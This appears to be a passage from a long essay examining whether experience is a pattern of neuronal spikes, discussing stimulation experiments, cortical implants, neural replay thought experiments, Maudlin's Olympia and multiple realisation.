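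Neither prediction fully succeeded in the data from 256 participants, which *Beyond Cortical Signatures* summarises. The prefrontal cortex didn't show the predicted burst when an image disappeared, although the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared and other regions responded when it disappeared. The back of the cortex didn't show the predicted sustained synchrony. Some activity there lasted as long as the image, as IIT's supporters had expected, and the prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, as workspace theorists had expected.

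These findings bear only indirectly on spikes. The consortium used fMRI, which follows blood flow, magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and electrodes that each picked up voltages from many thousands of cells. A small group of neurons could have stayed in synchrony without affecting any of these signals much. The participants also saw the images clearly, so the experiment compared longer experiences with shorter ones rather than seeing an image with failing to see it. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from many single neurons at once.

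### The cerebellum

Whatever the right pattern is, it doesn't seem to need the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. The patients IIT's supporters cite had lost most of their cerebellum, but in 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one. She didn't walk until she was seven and was still unsteady, but she could talk about her symptoms.

The cerebellum's main output cells, the Purkinje cells, typically fire dozens of times a second even when an animal is at rest. Some cerebellar neurons also time their spikes very precisely, so neither a high firing rate nor precise timing seems to be enough for experience.

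The cerebellum could contribute to consciousness without being necessary for it. Damage to it can affect planning, language and emotion as well as movement, and a brain that develops without one may organise itself differently. A spike theorist could therefore say that cerebellar firing makes some difference to what people experience. Excluding cerebellar firing is simpler, but the reason for excluding it can't be that its spikes look different on a list of which neurons fired and when.

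### Making a few neurons fire

Recordings show that neuronal firing is correlated with experience. To test whether firing can change experience, researchers have to make neurons fire, and they can now run such tests with surprisingly few cells.

In 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the part of the cortex that receives signals from their whiskers. They then used a fine pipette beside a neuron to make only that neuron fire a short burst. The rats responded slightly more often than on trials without stimulation, with the burst producing an extra response in about 5 percent of trials on average. Neurons that appeared to be inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* takes the result to mean that a rodent can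 perceive activity in a single neuron.

Optogenetics can use light to switch neurons on as well as off, and researchers can split a laser beam to strike several chosen cells at once. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, did this in the whisker area of the cortex in mice trained to respond to such stimulation. The mice began to detect it when about 14 neurons were active, and their performance levelled off at about 37. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so 14 is about one in five million. These numbers changed with practice, which suggests the mice had learned to use a signal they would previously have missed.

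In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues tried to produce a particular perception in mice. They taught the mice to respond differently to stripes of two orientations, and found which neurons in the visual cortex fired for each. When they stimulated about 20 neurons that normally fired for one orientation, the mice tended to respond as though they had been shown those stripes. Other neurons with similar responses also fired, and the resulting activity resembled what real stripes produced. *The emergence of molecular systems neuroscience* describes a related experiment on the visual cortex in which stimulating as few as two neurons changed both the network's firing and the animal's behaviour.

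The mice's responses don't prove that they hallucinated stripes, because people with damage to V1 can sometimes point correctly to things they say they can't see. The mice had also learned that a certain response brought a reward, and any detectable change in the right neurons might have prompted that response.

*Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* describes experiments in which researchers used light to stimulate about one cubic millimetre of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while the monkey looked at a picture. The monkeys had learned to signal when they were stimulated. A computer program altered the pictures until it found alterations that the monkeys mistook for stimulation. The altered pictures give some idea of what the stimulation looked like to the monkeys, but only to the extent that the monkeys' mistakes show that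 the two looked alike.

### Spots of light for blind people

Surgeons could ask people what brain stimulation was like well before anyone could choose which individual neurons to stimulate. *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* begins its history of visual implants in 1968, when Brindley and Lewin placed electrodes over the visual cortex of a blind woman. Stimulating the right half of her brain made her see light on the left. William Dobelle and colleagues later found that spots of light, called phosphenes, appeared as soon as stimulation began and disappeared when it stopped.

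Early implants could convey simple information. *Playing the electric light orchestra* reports that one system used six electrodes to present braille letters as patterns of phosphenes, with 73 to 85 percent accuracy. Another system, with a camera and 64 electrodes, helped a blind person find their way between objects in a room.

Eduardo Fernández and colleagues published a more precise test in 2021. They implanted 96 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. According to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*, 88 of the electrodes produced phosphenes, and the minimum current needed averaged about 67 microamperes. She could distinguish between phosphenes produced by electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart, and after training she recognised letters such as L, C and O. Surgeons removed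 the implant after six months, as planned, without complications.

She saw arrangements of spots rather than ordinary letters, and better equipment may not change that. In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, Fine and Boynton (2024) built a model of V1 that predicted the position, size, brightness and shape of phosphenes reported in many earlier studies. The model suggests that the organisation of the visual cortex will limit what people can see with cortical implants, which were in three clinical trials at the time. An electrode excites neighbouring cells together, including cells that respond to opposite features and rarely fire together in normal vision. If experience depends on the pattern of firing and not just the amount, such firing should look like a blob of light rather than an object.

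The brain also changes during these trials. In the 2021 patient, fast electrical activity near the implant and synchrony between electrodes slowly declined, perhaps because the cortex was adapting. Alfaro, Soo and colleagues (2026) report in *The unexpected sight* that visual function improved after stimulation of the human visual cortex. If stimulation can improve natural vision, it must change the tissue as well as add spikes.

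| Experiment | Neurons made to fire | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Houweling and Brecht, rats | 1 | An extra response in about 5% of trials |
| Dalgleish and colleagues, mice | About 14 at threshold, 37 for best performance | Detection of the stimulation |
| Marshel and colleagues, mice | About 20, with others joining in | The response for one orientation of stripes |
| Fernández and colleagues, one woman | Unknown number around each electrode | Spots of light from 88 of 96 electrodes |

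### Everything else that stimulation sets off

The phosphenes are the best evidence that making neurons fire can change experience, at least in a brain that otherwise works normally. They count against the idea that cortical firing is a byproduct with no influence on what people see. They don't establish that the spikes are the experience, because nobody has found a way to add spikes to a living brain without changing other things.

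Light that makes a neuron fire also changes the voltage in its dendrites, activates its synapses and alters the local electric field. These effects all occur within a few milliseconds, and proponents of each rival theory can cite at least one of them.

Electrodes are even less selective. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* explains that they often activate passing axons, perhaps more readily than nearby cell bodies. A phosphene might therefore depend on neurons some distance from the electrode. Light aimed at individual cells avoids much of this problem, and it can also drive different neurons at different rates and in a chosen order.

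Even then, the experimenter chooses only the first few spikes. Dalgleish and colleagues found that exciting one group of neurons inhibited its neighbours, and Marshel and colleagues found that a small group could recruit many others. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* describes how connections within V1 can strengthen weak signals and suppress strong ones. The same stimulation can also have different effects at different times. Arousal changes how the cortex responds to a stimulus and how well an animal detects it. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* reports that the effect of cortical activity on perception also varies with the animal's state and with what else the animal is sensing.

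Marshel and colleagues found that small groups of neurons in layer 5 were as effective as larger groups in layers 2 and 3. This might favour a rival view, in which the large layer 5 cells with their long dendrites are especially important for experience. But layer 5 also sends many of the cortex's signals to regions that control movement, so a few of its neurons may have influenced the mouse's response more directly.

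An experimenter could try to isolate the spikes by blocking the synapses of the stimulated neurons. The cells would still fire, but they would no longer excite or inhibit others in the usual way. If a blind volunteer then saw nothing, a spike theorist could attribute this to the missing wider pattern of firing, and a functionalist could attribute it to the missing causal connections. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to block the synapses and use outside stimulation to produce every spike the synapses would have caused.

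## Whether replaying the same spikes would recreate the experience

Gidon and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a brain's neurons keep firing the same spikes, supplied from outside, while they lose first their influence on one another, then their working synapses, and finally their places in the brain. Nobody can do this to a real brain, but someone who thinks that an experience is a spike pattern has to say that the experience would survive all three changes.

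### The same spikes in a brain that comes apart

In a thought experiment, a woman looks at a screen and presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every spike in her brain. Real equipment is far from able to do this. The largest electrode array that Gidon and colleagues could cite in 2022 had 65,536 channels, about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain.

The experimenters then replay the recording into the same neurons with voltage clamps, amplifiers that measure a cell's voltage and inject current to hold it at a chosen value. Physiologists routinely use clamps on single cells. In the squid's giant synapse, they have imposed a recorded spike on the sending cell, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. With a clamp on every cell body, each of the woman's neurons repeats its recorded voltage, whatever signals reach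 it. If neuron B fired 5 milliseconds after neuron A the first time, it does so again, but Gidon and colleagues attribute B's replayed spike to the clamp and not to A. The motor neurons repeat their spikes too, so her finger presses the button whether or not she sees anything.

Next, the experimenters block the synapses. They have given her receptors that work normally until exposed to light, which closes them. With the light on, no neuron in her brain can excite or inhibit another. This would normally disrupt firing everywhere, but the clamps supply every spike, so the firing doesn't change. The experimenters leave the connections from the brain to the spinal cord working, and her finger presses the button again.

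Finally, surgeons cut out the visual cortex and put it in a dish. Tissue from epilepsy operations can stay alive for a couple of days, so the clamps can keep replaying the spikes after the cortex is removed. The rest of the brain stays in place and still moves the woman's finger. If she still sees green, further cuts shouldn't matter either, and she should still see green when each of her 86 billion neurons is in a separate dish.

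Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells with parts that affect one another in the same way, whereas Gidon and colleagues imagine keeping the cells but stopping them from affecting one another.

The spike pattern is the same in the original brain, the clamped brain and the scattered one, so the identity claim and the sufficiency claim each imply that all three have the experience. The narrow reading doesn't avoid this, because the scattered neurons are alive. The result is strange, though that alone doesn't refute a theory. A more serious problem is that only a timetable connects a neuron in Lima with one in Tokyo. A spike theorist has to explain why these neurons share an experience, when half of one person's neurons and half of another's presumably don't.

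Anyone who denies that the scattered neurons see green has to say when the experience ended. If it ended when the replay began, the same spikes occurred once with the experience and once without it, so the identity claim is false. If it ended when the synapses closed, then synapses contribute something besides causing spikes. This second answer fits the biological critics' view, because transmitter still reaches its receptors during the replay and changes the voltage in the dendrites, and closing the receptors stops this. It is harder to argue that the experience ended with the surgery, which only cut connections that had already stopped working.

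Adding more processes to the list wouldn't help much. Gidon and colleagues point out that experimenters could in principle also record and replay calcium levels and other processes. These processes occur in or beside particular cells, so experimenters could replay them even with the cells in scattered dishes.

### Zuboff's divided brain

Gidon and colleagues took the idea from Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981). In it, a rich young man has a disease that spares only his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by inducing the right patterns of firing. One night a drunken watchman stumbles, and his arm splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

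The friends consider joining the halves with wires, but impulses would cross too slowly and spoil the timing. So they fit each half with a cartridge that delivers the impulses the other half would have sent, on schedule. Since the halves no longer exchange anything, the friends see no need to keep them in one laboratory, or even to run them on the same day. A thousand years later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant.

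A character called Cassander keeps asking whether the friends have discarded something essential, such as closeness, causal connection or simultaneous firing. The others reply that the neurons can't detect the difference, and that a mouth connected to the brain would report the same pleasures. But the mouth would say the same words even if the experiences had stopped.

An attendant called Spoilar eventually argues that the friends' reasoning makes the baths unnecessary. The attendants already replace worn-out neurons with new ones of the same type, and if neither a neuron's position nor its identity matters, the neurons firing in the attendants' own heads would work just as well.

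It is easy to calculate how readily patterns would turn up in this way. Suppose neuron A fires at 3, 14 and 31 milliseconds, B at 8, 27 and 49, and C at 15 and 33. If the 86 billion neurons in one head each fired at random about five times a second, the chance of a spike in any given millisecond would be 0.005. The number of neurons matching A over 50 milliseconds, to the nearest millisecond, would be about

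$$86 \times 10^9 \times 0.005^3 \times 0.995^{47} \approx 8{,}500$$

About as many would match B, and 1.7 million would match C. Real neurons don't fire at random, but any brain would still contain many copies of a pattern this small. Finding larger patterns would take more neurons, but the search could include the brains of about eight billion people.

Spoilar concludes that if experiences are so easy to produce, nobody can treat their own as evidence about the world. That includes the experiences from which people learned that they have neurons, so the theory undermines the evidence for it unless Cassander was right about at least some of his conditions.

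A spike theorist can reply that the list includes only particular neurons, so cells in other people's heads don't count. But the theorist then has to explain what makes a cell in a dish still neuron A of this woman's brain. If it counts because it used to be in her head, her experience depends on the cell's history as well as its present firing.

### Where each theory puts the loss

Gidon and colleagues ask when, according to each theory of consciousness, the woman would stop seeing green.

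| Theory, and what it ties consciousness to | When experience ends, according to Gidon and colleagues | How a supporter could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch: firing in particular neurons | Never | The firing may matter because of its effects on other neurons |
| Recurrent processing: feedback between cortical areas | Never | If clamps override every input, there is no feedback |
| Global neuronal workspace: information becoming available across the brain | Possibly never | Nothing can use the information once the synapses close |
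| Higher-order theories: the brain's representation of its own states | Possibly never | A forced state may not represent anything |
| Semir Zeki: separate "micro-consciousnesses" in different regions | Never, and the removed visual cortex might see green on its own | A single neuron in a dish is not a region |
| Dendritic integration theory: coupling within layer 5 cells | The theory doesn't settle it | A clamp on the cell body bypasses the coupling |
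| Field theories: the brain's electromagnetic field | When surgeons remove tissue | The field may change earlier |
| Integrated information theory: the system's causes and effects upon itself | At the replay | Probably no disagreement |
| Searle: the brain's causal powers | The theory doesn't settle it | It depends on which powers matter |

These verdicts depend partly on how the theories are interpreted. For example, Gidon and colleagues assume feedback matters because it makes certain neurons fire, and a replay can make them fire without it. A supporter of recurrent processing could say that the feedback's influence on those neurons matters in itself. Gidon and colleagues suspect that such requirements may be ad hoc, added only to avoid implying that the scattered brain is conscious.

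In judging field theories, they assume that neither the clamps nor the closed synapses disturb the relevant field. That is unlikely, because currents through synaptic receptors contribute to the field, and closing the receptors stops those currents. A supporter of McFadden's theory could therefore deny that the woman sees green well before any surgery.

Matthew Larkum, one of the three authors, said in a Brain Inspired interview (*BI 138 Matthew Larkum*) that he was agnostic and torn, but would probably deny that the replay produced an experience.

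The answer would matter in practice. If researchers replayed the firing of an animal in agony, the animal would behave as if in agony, but depending on the theory, it would either suffer again or be as unconscious as under a strong anaesthetic. Gidon and colleagues also note that if experience requires neurons to affect one another, a visual implant that controlled more and more of them might eventually weaken the patient's vision. This would be hard to detect, because if the implant controlled only the visual cortex, and did so perfectly, the rest of the brain would receive the same spikes as from a real green light, and the patient would sincerely say that she saw green. Functionalists who think that Chalmers's Joe couldn't be badly wrong about his own experience should hesitate to say that this patient is badly wrong about hers.

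### An informal poll

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro asked people on Twitter a similar series of questions, and *How much can we change the causality of the brain and keep consciousness?*, a post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, reports the results. Schapiro asked readers to imagine waving at a mirror for 30 seconds while someone records every spike. She then asked whether they would still see themselves waving in each of the following cases.

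| Case | Share who said yes | Same spike pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Clamps make the same neurons fire in the same order | 70% | Yes |
| The same, with transmitters blocked at every synapse | 28% | Yes |
| Laboratories around the world each make some of the neurons fire, on a precise schedule | 24% | Yes |
| The same, but a mistake about time zones puts the spikes in the wrong order | 11% | No |

A consistent spike theorist would say yes to the first three cases and no to the last. Only 13 percent gave that set of answers, assuming that everyone who accepted a later case also accepted the earlier ones. The largest drop in yes answers, 42 percentage points, came when the synapses were closed, even though closing them changes no spikes. Scattering the neurons, which Gidon and colleagues present as the absurd result, made little further difference.

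These figures are weak evidence even of people's opinions, because the post doesn't say how many people responded, and respondents chose whether to answer. Schapiro also allowed the second experience to be only similar to the first, which makes it easier to say yes. A poll of this kind can measure only people's assumptions. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, a later preprint, also varies the physical form of a replayed pattern to bring out readers' assumptions.

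The post's author objects that a person with blocked synapses couldn't store any memory of the episode, and so would afterwards seem to have blacked out. But people under some sedatives can hold a conversation and later remember none of it, so a missing memory doesn't show there was no experience.

### A clamp that injects no current

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, used replay to argue against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation produces experience in any material. They simulated five neurons, *a* to *e*, to represent a visual cortex, and two input nodes to represent the relay from the eyes. Each neuron received signals from three of the others. Green light turned on both input nodes, which excited *a* and *b*, and all five neurons fired. Red light turned on only the input to *b*, so only *b* fired, and blue light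 likewise made only *a* fire. The argument is meant to apply to any computation a reader thinks is conscious, so it does not depend on these five neurons being conscious.

Their clamp worked by feedback. In essence, it injected a current

$$I_{\text{clamp}}(t) = \frac{V_{\text{rec}}(t) - V(t)}{R}$$

where $V_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded voltage, *V* the neuron's present voltage, and *R* the electrode's small resistance. The further a neuron strays from the recording, the larger the correction. If it doesn't stray, the current is zero.

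| Light | Clamp, set to the green recording | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | *b* only | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the missing inputs to *a* and *b* |
| Red | On | All five | Replaces the missing input to *a* |
| Green | On | All five | None |

In the last row, the clamp is on but has nothing to correct, because the neurons excite one another exactly as they would without it. If someone had changed the light to red, however, the clamp would have made all five fire anyway. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes every alternative course of activity without changing what happened.

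Gidon and colleagues argue that this creates a paradox for computational functionalists. A computation includes what the system would have done with other inputs, so the clamp has changed the computation, perhaps reducing it to a fixed sequence. If experience depends on the computation, the clamp may have changed or abolished the experience. But the clamp did nothing to the neurons, and they ask how it could then change what the brain experiences.

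The simulation also casts doubt on their earlier description of replay. With no light, the clamp mainly had to replace the two missing inputs. Once *a* and *b* had fired, their signals helped to drive the other neurons much as before. A feedback clamp on every neuron in a woman's brain might therefore act largely as a substitute for her eyes, and A might still be a cause of B's spike. The clamps would have to supply every spike only once the synapses were blocked. This may explain why many people see blocking the synapses as a bigger change than the replay.

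### Whether an idle device can matter

Functionalists can say that the clamp has changed the system's organisation, because the neurons and amplifiers together can no longer respond to red. Gidon and colleagues agree, and their argument depends on this point. They compare the clamp with green glasses, which also make every scene produce the same activity but leave the network able to respond to other inputs. The two sides disagree about whether a change in organisation can alter an experience without altering anything that happens in the brain.

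A car with a locked steering wheel can't turn, but on a straight road it moves exactly as an unlocked car does. An idle clamp can remove experience if experience is like the ability to turn, but not if it is like the motion. A toothache seems to be something that happens rather than an ability, which favours Gidon and colleagues. A functionalist can reply that this impression comes from introspection, which doesn't reveal what a toothache depends on.

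In 1969 Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, which philosophers have argued about since. A man decides to commit a crime, and a device in his brain would make him commit it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible for the crime although he had no alternative. This supports the idea that idle devices don't matter to responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether they matter to experience.

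In a living brain, ion channels open and close at random, so each neuron would constantly stray a little from the recording, and the clamp would have to cancel the new noise and restore the old. A functionalist could say that these corrections are a real intervention. But functionalists usually think that a computer could be conscious too, and a digital computer can repeat a run exactly, which would leave the clamp nothing to correct.

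### Maudlin's lazy machine

The same puzzle can run in the other direction, with idle parts that add alternatives. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that three claims can't all be true:

- Running a certain program on a certain input is sufficient for an experience.
- Nothing is conscious unless it performs some non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

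Maudlin starts with a machine called Klara, which runs the program and stores information in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for one symbol and an empty trough for another. He notes which troughs Klara visits during one run and rearranges them so that the visits go in order from left to right. A simple arm can then travel along the row, filling and emptying the same troughs as Klara did. The arm alone isn't running the program, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

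Maudlin then restores the alternatives. He puts a float in each trough and chains it to a copy of Klara. A wooden block jams each copy at the stage Klara had reached at that trough. If a trough held the wrong amount of water, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over. Maudlin calls this arrangement Olympia. It would respond correctly to any input, so it runs the program. On the original input, however, no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. All the physical activity is in the arm and the latches it releases as it passes.

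The first claim implies that Olympia has the experience, and the second that the arm alone doesn't. But their activity is the same, so the third claim implies that both have it or neither does. Maudlin then imagines the chains rusting until they are too weak to pull out the blocks, at which point Olympia stops running the program. A computationalist has to say that her toothache ends at that moment, although nothing in the machine has moved differently.

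Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that a system's activity can stay the same even if what it would have done in other circumstances changes. If an engineer removes pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, though a ball that started differently and would have hit those pins now takes a different path.

He applies the same reasoning to the brain. Suppose two complete recordings of a person's firing match exactly, but between them someone has cut a synapse that played no part in either. He thinks a computationalist has to allow that the person might be conscious the first time and not the second. That overstates the problem, since one synapse in trillions is a tiny change in organisation. But the change could be larger. If neurons fired at random five times a second, about 78 percent of them would stay silent for any given 50 milliseconds.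 A surgeon who cut their outgoing synapses for that time would remove most of the brain's connections without changing a spike. (Supporters of integrated information theory accept that silent neurons can matter in this way.)

### Replies to Maudlin

Functionalists could say that experience depends only on the sequence of states that actually occurs, and not on what the system would have done with other inputs. But Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the sequence of states that a given program produces on a given input. On this view, a rock would have any experience that a program could have. Bishop concludes that functionalism can't explain experience at all. In a later chapter, *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"*, Klein points out that Maudlin's own argument doesn't need the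 claim about rocks.

*Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations a machine actually carries out. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, gives an answer in which both the alternatives and the activity matter. In his view, the activity of computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so extra structure nearby isn't part of the computation.

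A glass wrapped in foam won't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile, because fragility is a property of the glass itself. A neuron under an idle clamp could likewise keep its disposition to respond to red, even though the clamp would prevent that response. Its ordinary response to green would still count as computing, and the experience could continue. If a clamp completely overrode the neuron's inputs, the same voltage changes would occur, but they would not be the neuron's response to those inputs. A functionalist could therefore still deny that such a replay produces experience.

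This is a promising answer to the idle clamp, but it requires functionalists to consider what each component is like in itself, not only how the whole system would behave. Functionalists who follow Chalmers may not mind, since they already compare systems component by component. Maudlin says that his argument does not rule out a conscious silicon brain whose parts affect one another as neurons do.

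Gidon and colleagues suggest instead that experience may depend on "natural" alternatives, which come from the brain's own composition and structure. They think these can't be removed without physically changing the brain. But an idle clamp in a living brain would also stop the neurons from responding to red. If the natural alternatives survive because they belong to the neurons, a functionalist can say the same about the alternatives in a computation.

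### Adding location or causes to the pattern

A spike theorist who denies that the scattered brain would be conscious could require the neurons to be close together. This would rule out neurons in separate dishes, but not the clamped brain with its synapses blocked. The theorist would also have to set a maximum distance, and any particular choice seems arbitrary because brains differ in size. Unlike a field theorist, a spike theorist has no obvious reason to care about distance.

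Relativity sets a rough limit on how far apart the neurons could be. If they lay at opposite ends of the galaxy, 100,000 light years apart, two observers passing each other at one metre a second would disagree by almost three hours about which spikes were simultaneous. No single list of spike times would then be correct. For the same observers, the disagreement across the earth is less than a billionth of a second, so neurons in Lima and Tokyo would still have a clear pattern.

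The theorist could do better by adding causation, and say that an experience is a pattern of spikes that actually cause one another. Maudlin recommends something similar in a note on Zuboff. He thinks that a list of firings doesn't capture what matters about the brain, and that even adding the right facts about how the neurons would have fired in other circumstances isn't enough without active causal connections. The proposals give different results in the main cases.

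| Experience depends on | Overriding replay | Synapses blocked | Scattered neurons | Idle clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list of spikes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The list, in neurons close together | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spikes that actually cause one another | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the whole system would do, including alternatives | No | No | No | No, or a changed experience |

The version with causes avoids the problems of the scattered brain and the idle clamp. Gidon and colleagues ask why causes should matter, since replaying the activity of the heart's muscle cells would still pump blood even if no cell set off the next. But pumping is an effect on something outside the muscle. The brain's corresponding effect is the button press, which the replay also produces. Other activities, such as conversation, depend on the parts responding to one another. If someone plays the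 two halves of a recorded telephone call into two telephones, the sounds are the same, but nobody is having a conversation. The dispute is over whether seeing green is more like pumping blood or conversing.

The theorist also has to say how many of the causes can come from outside. Some clearly can, since electrodes in the visual cortex make blind people see spots of light. Inhibition is a greater difficulty, because when one neuron stops another from firing, there is no spike to list. The natural way to describe the first neuron's effect is that the second would otherwise have fired, so the account again depends on what would have happened in other circumstances.

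One spike causes another through transmitter release and small voltage changes, which a spike pattern leaves out. If these processes are part of the experience, the experience consists of more than spikes. A theorist could still say that it consists of spikes if all that matters is that one spike caused another, by whatever route. But the experience would no longer be a spike pattern in the original sense, because two brains with the same neurons firing at the same times could have different experiences if the causal links between their spikes differed.

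## When a pattern in another material counts as the same pattern

The neurons in the replay experiment stayed alive, even in separate dishes. A chip would replace them with transistors. Whether it could have the same pattern depends on what "the same pattern" means, and both obvious definitions raise problems for the identity claim.

The narrow reading excludes silicon only because of how the theorist defines "spike", so it gives us no information about chips themselves. The broad reading covers far too much. Like the nation of card readers, 86 billion lamps on timers could have the same pattern as the whole brain of someone with a toothache, but few people would expect the lamps to be in pain.

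A theorist can exclude the lamps by requiring each event to affect later events as a spike would. But the theory then defines the pattern by the role each event plays, whatever its material, as functionalists already do. Functionalism faces a similar difficulty. Functionalists had accused identity theorists of denying minds to creatures that have them, and behaviourists of attributing minds to things that lack them. Block argued that versions of functionalism have the same two faults.

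### Putnam's octopus

By the mid-1970s the identity theory had few supporters left, largely because of an argument from multiple realisation. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) wrote that an identity theorist would have to find a physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could ever be in.

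Putnam granted that such a state might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. But the identity theory covers every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, were a different physical state in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some such case exists. He refused to take seriously any attempt to save the theory by defining "one state or the other" as a single state. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. We judge that an animal is hungry from its behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry.

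This was a prediction about what biologists would find, and the octopus is a weak example against spikes in particular, because molluscs have spikes too. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how spikes arise by experimenting on squid. But we can't pair an octopus's neurons with our own. It has roughly half a billion and we have 86 billion, so "neuron A fired at 3 milliseconds" means nothing for an octopus until someone decides which of its cells is A.

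Nobody can match the cortical neurons of two people one to one. A theorist who thinks that two people can have the same kind of toothache therefore has to identify neurons by their location, their cell type, or what they respond to and affect. A chip has no cortical layers or cell types, so comparing it with a brain has to rely mostly on what its parts respond to and affect, which makes function part of the definition of the pattern.

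One reply to Putnam is to restrict each identity between a mental state and a brain state to one kind of creature. *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (Polger and Shapiro, 2023) recounts that David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim suggested around 1970 that pain might be one kind of brain state in humans and another in octopuses. Physics has a precedent, since temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules in a gas but can't be that in a vacuum filled with radiation. This reply makes the identity theory compatible with pain in octopuses, but it doesn't settle whether chips can feel pain. Someone would have to know that chips feel pain before they could find the identity that holds for chips.

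### Comparing at the same grain

Bechtel and Mundale think Putnam made an unfair comparison (*Multiple Realizability Revisited*, 1997, expanded into a journal article in 1999). He described hunger coarsely enough that humans and octopuses share it, but described their brains in enough detail that the brains differ. Octopus hunger also differs from ours when described in detail, because octopuses want different food and look for it differently. The brain states might match too if they were described as coarsely as hunger.

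They also argue that neuroscientists routinely assume, contrary to multiple realisation, that different brains do the same task in similar ways. Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas in the early twentieth century, drew on 55 species of mammals and gave matching areas the same number. Researchers still study vision in macaques to learn about vision in people. Brain-imaging studies average brain activity across many people, and a signal would hardly survive the averaging if each person's brain did the task differently.

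The point about grain helps the spike theorist, because an experience and its spikes should be described in similar detail. Pain in general should be compared with a loosely described kind of firing, and this morning's exact toothache with an exact list of spikes. It is therefore unfair to object that no two people in pain have the same spikes to a tenth of a millisecond, since "pain" describes their experiences only in general terms.

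But the two descriptions have no common scale. Nobody knows how many milliseconds of timing correspond to a barely noticeable difference in pain. Until someone finds out, a theorist can always adjust the grain so that experiences and patterns match one to one, and then no evidence could count against the identity. Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, also disputes the biology, comparing early vision in different species to argue that diverse physical mechanisms produce the same functional properties. Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to organic life. The similarity between a macaque's cortex and ours is no evidence about silicon, which doesn't share our ancestry.

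### When a difference in mechanism counts

Not every physical difference makes a new realisation. *On multiple realization* (2017) mentions two watches, one of which has a slightly longer hand, a difference that doesn't matter to what makes each of them a watch. Polger and Shapiro (2017), in *Bird Brains*, summarise the test from their 2016 book. Two things realise the same kind in different ways if they meet four conditions:

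1. One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second system are among those that unite them in the first.
4. The difference is not just the ordinary variation found among members of the first kind.

A clockwork watch and a quartz watch meet the conditions. Both tell the time, one by means of a spring and the other by means of a crystal. Two clockwork watches, one of which runs slow, fail the fourth condition.

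Some famous biological examples fail as well. Experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the animals grew up able to respond to light with it. *The Multiple Realization Book*, Godman's review of Polger and Shapiro's book of that title, discusses why they don't count this as multiple realization. The rewired cortex supported poorer vision and developed much of the structure of visual cortex, so to the extent that the function was the same, the mechanism was too.

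A silicon neuron passes the test as a device that fires when its input reaches a threshold, since it uses transistors where a neuron uses ion channels. We can't say whether it passes as something that contributes to a toothache until we know whether it meets the first condition, which is the question we wanted to answer. Imagined cases don't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists some common ones, including silicon androids and Martians with green slime in their skulls. Polger and Shapiro argue in *Evidence and Modality* that claims about what is possible also need evidence, and that the standard of proof should be higher when there are no actual cases.

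Polger and Shapiro explain that an abstract description leaves out details that the thing described still has. An equation for a ball rolling down a slope can omit what the ball is made of, yet nobody treats this as a discovery about multiple realisation. A spike theorist may feel that a list of spikes already settles whether another material can have the same pattern, because the list contains only times and labels and no membranes. But the list is also an abstract description, and the neurons it describes still have membranes.

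They direct the same criticism at Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines computation as the processing of "medium-independent" signals, for which only differences along some dimension matter, not the material. If medium-independence means by definition that many materials will do, then calling the brain a computer assumes this and can't be an argument for it. The broad reading of the identity claim has the same weakness because it defines a spike as any timed event. That definition guarantees that a chip can have the pattern, but gives no reason to think that the experience comes with it.

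### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

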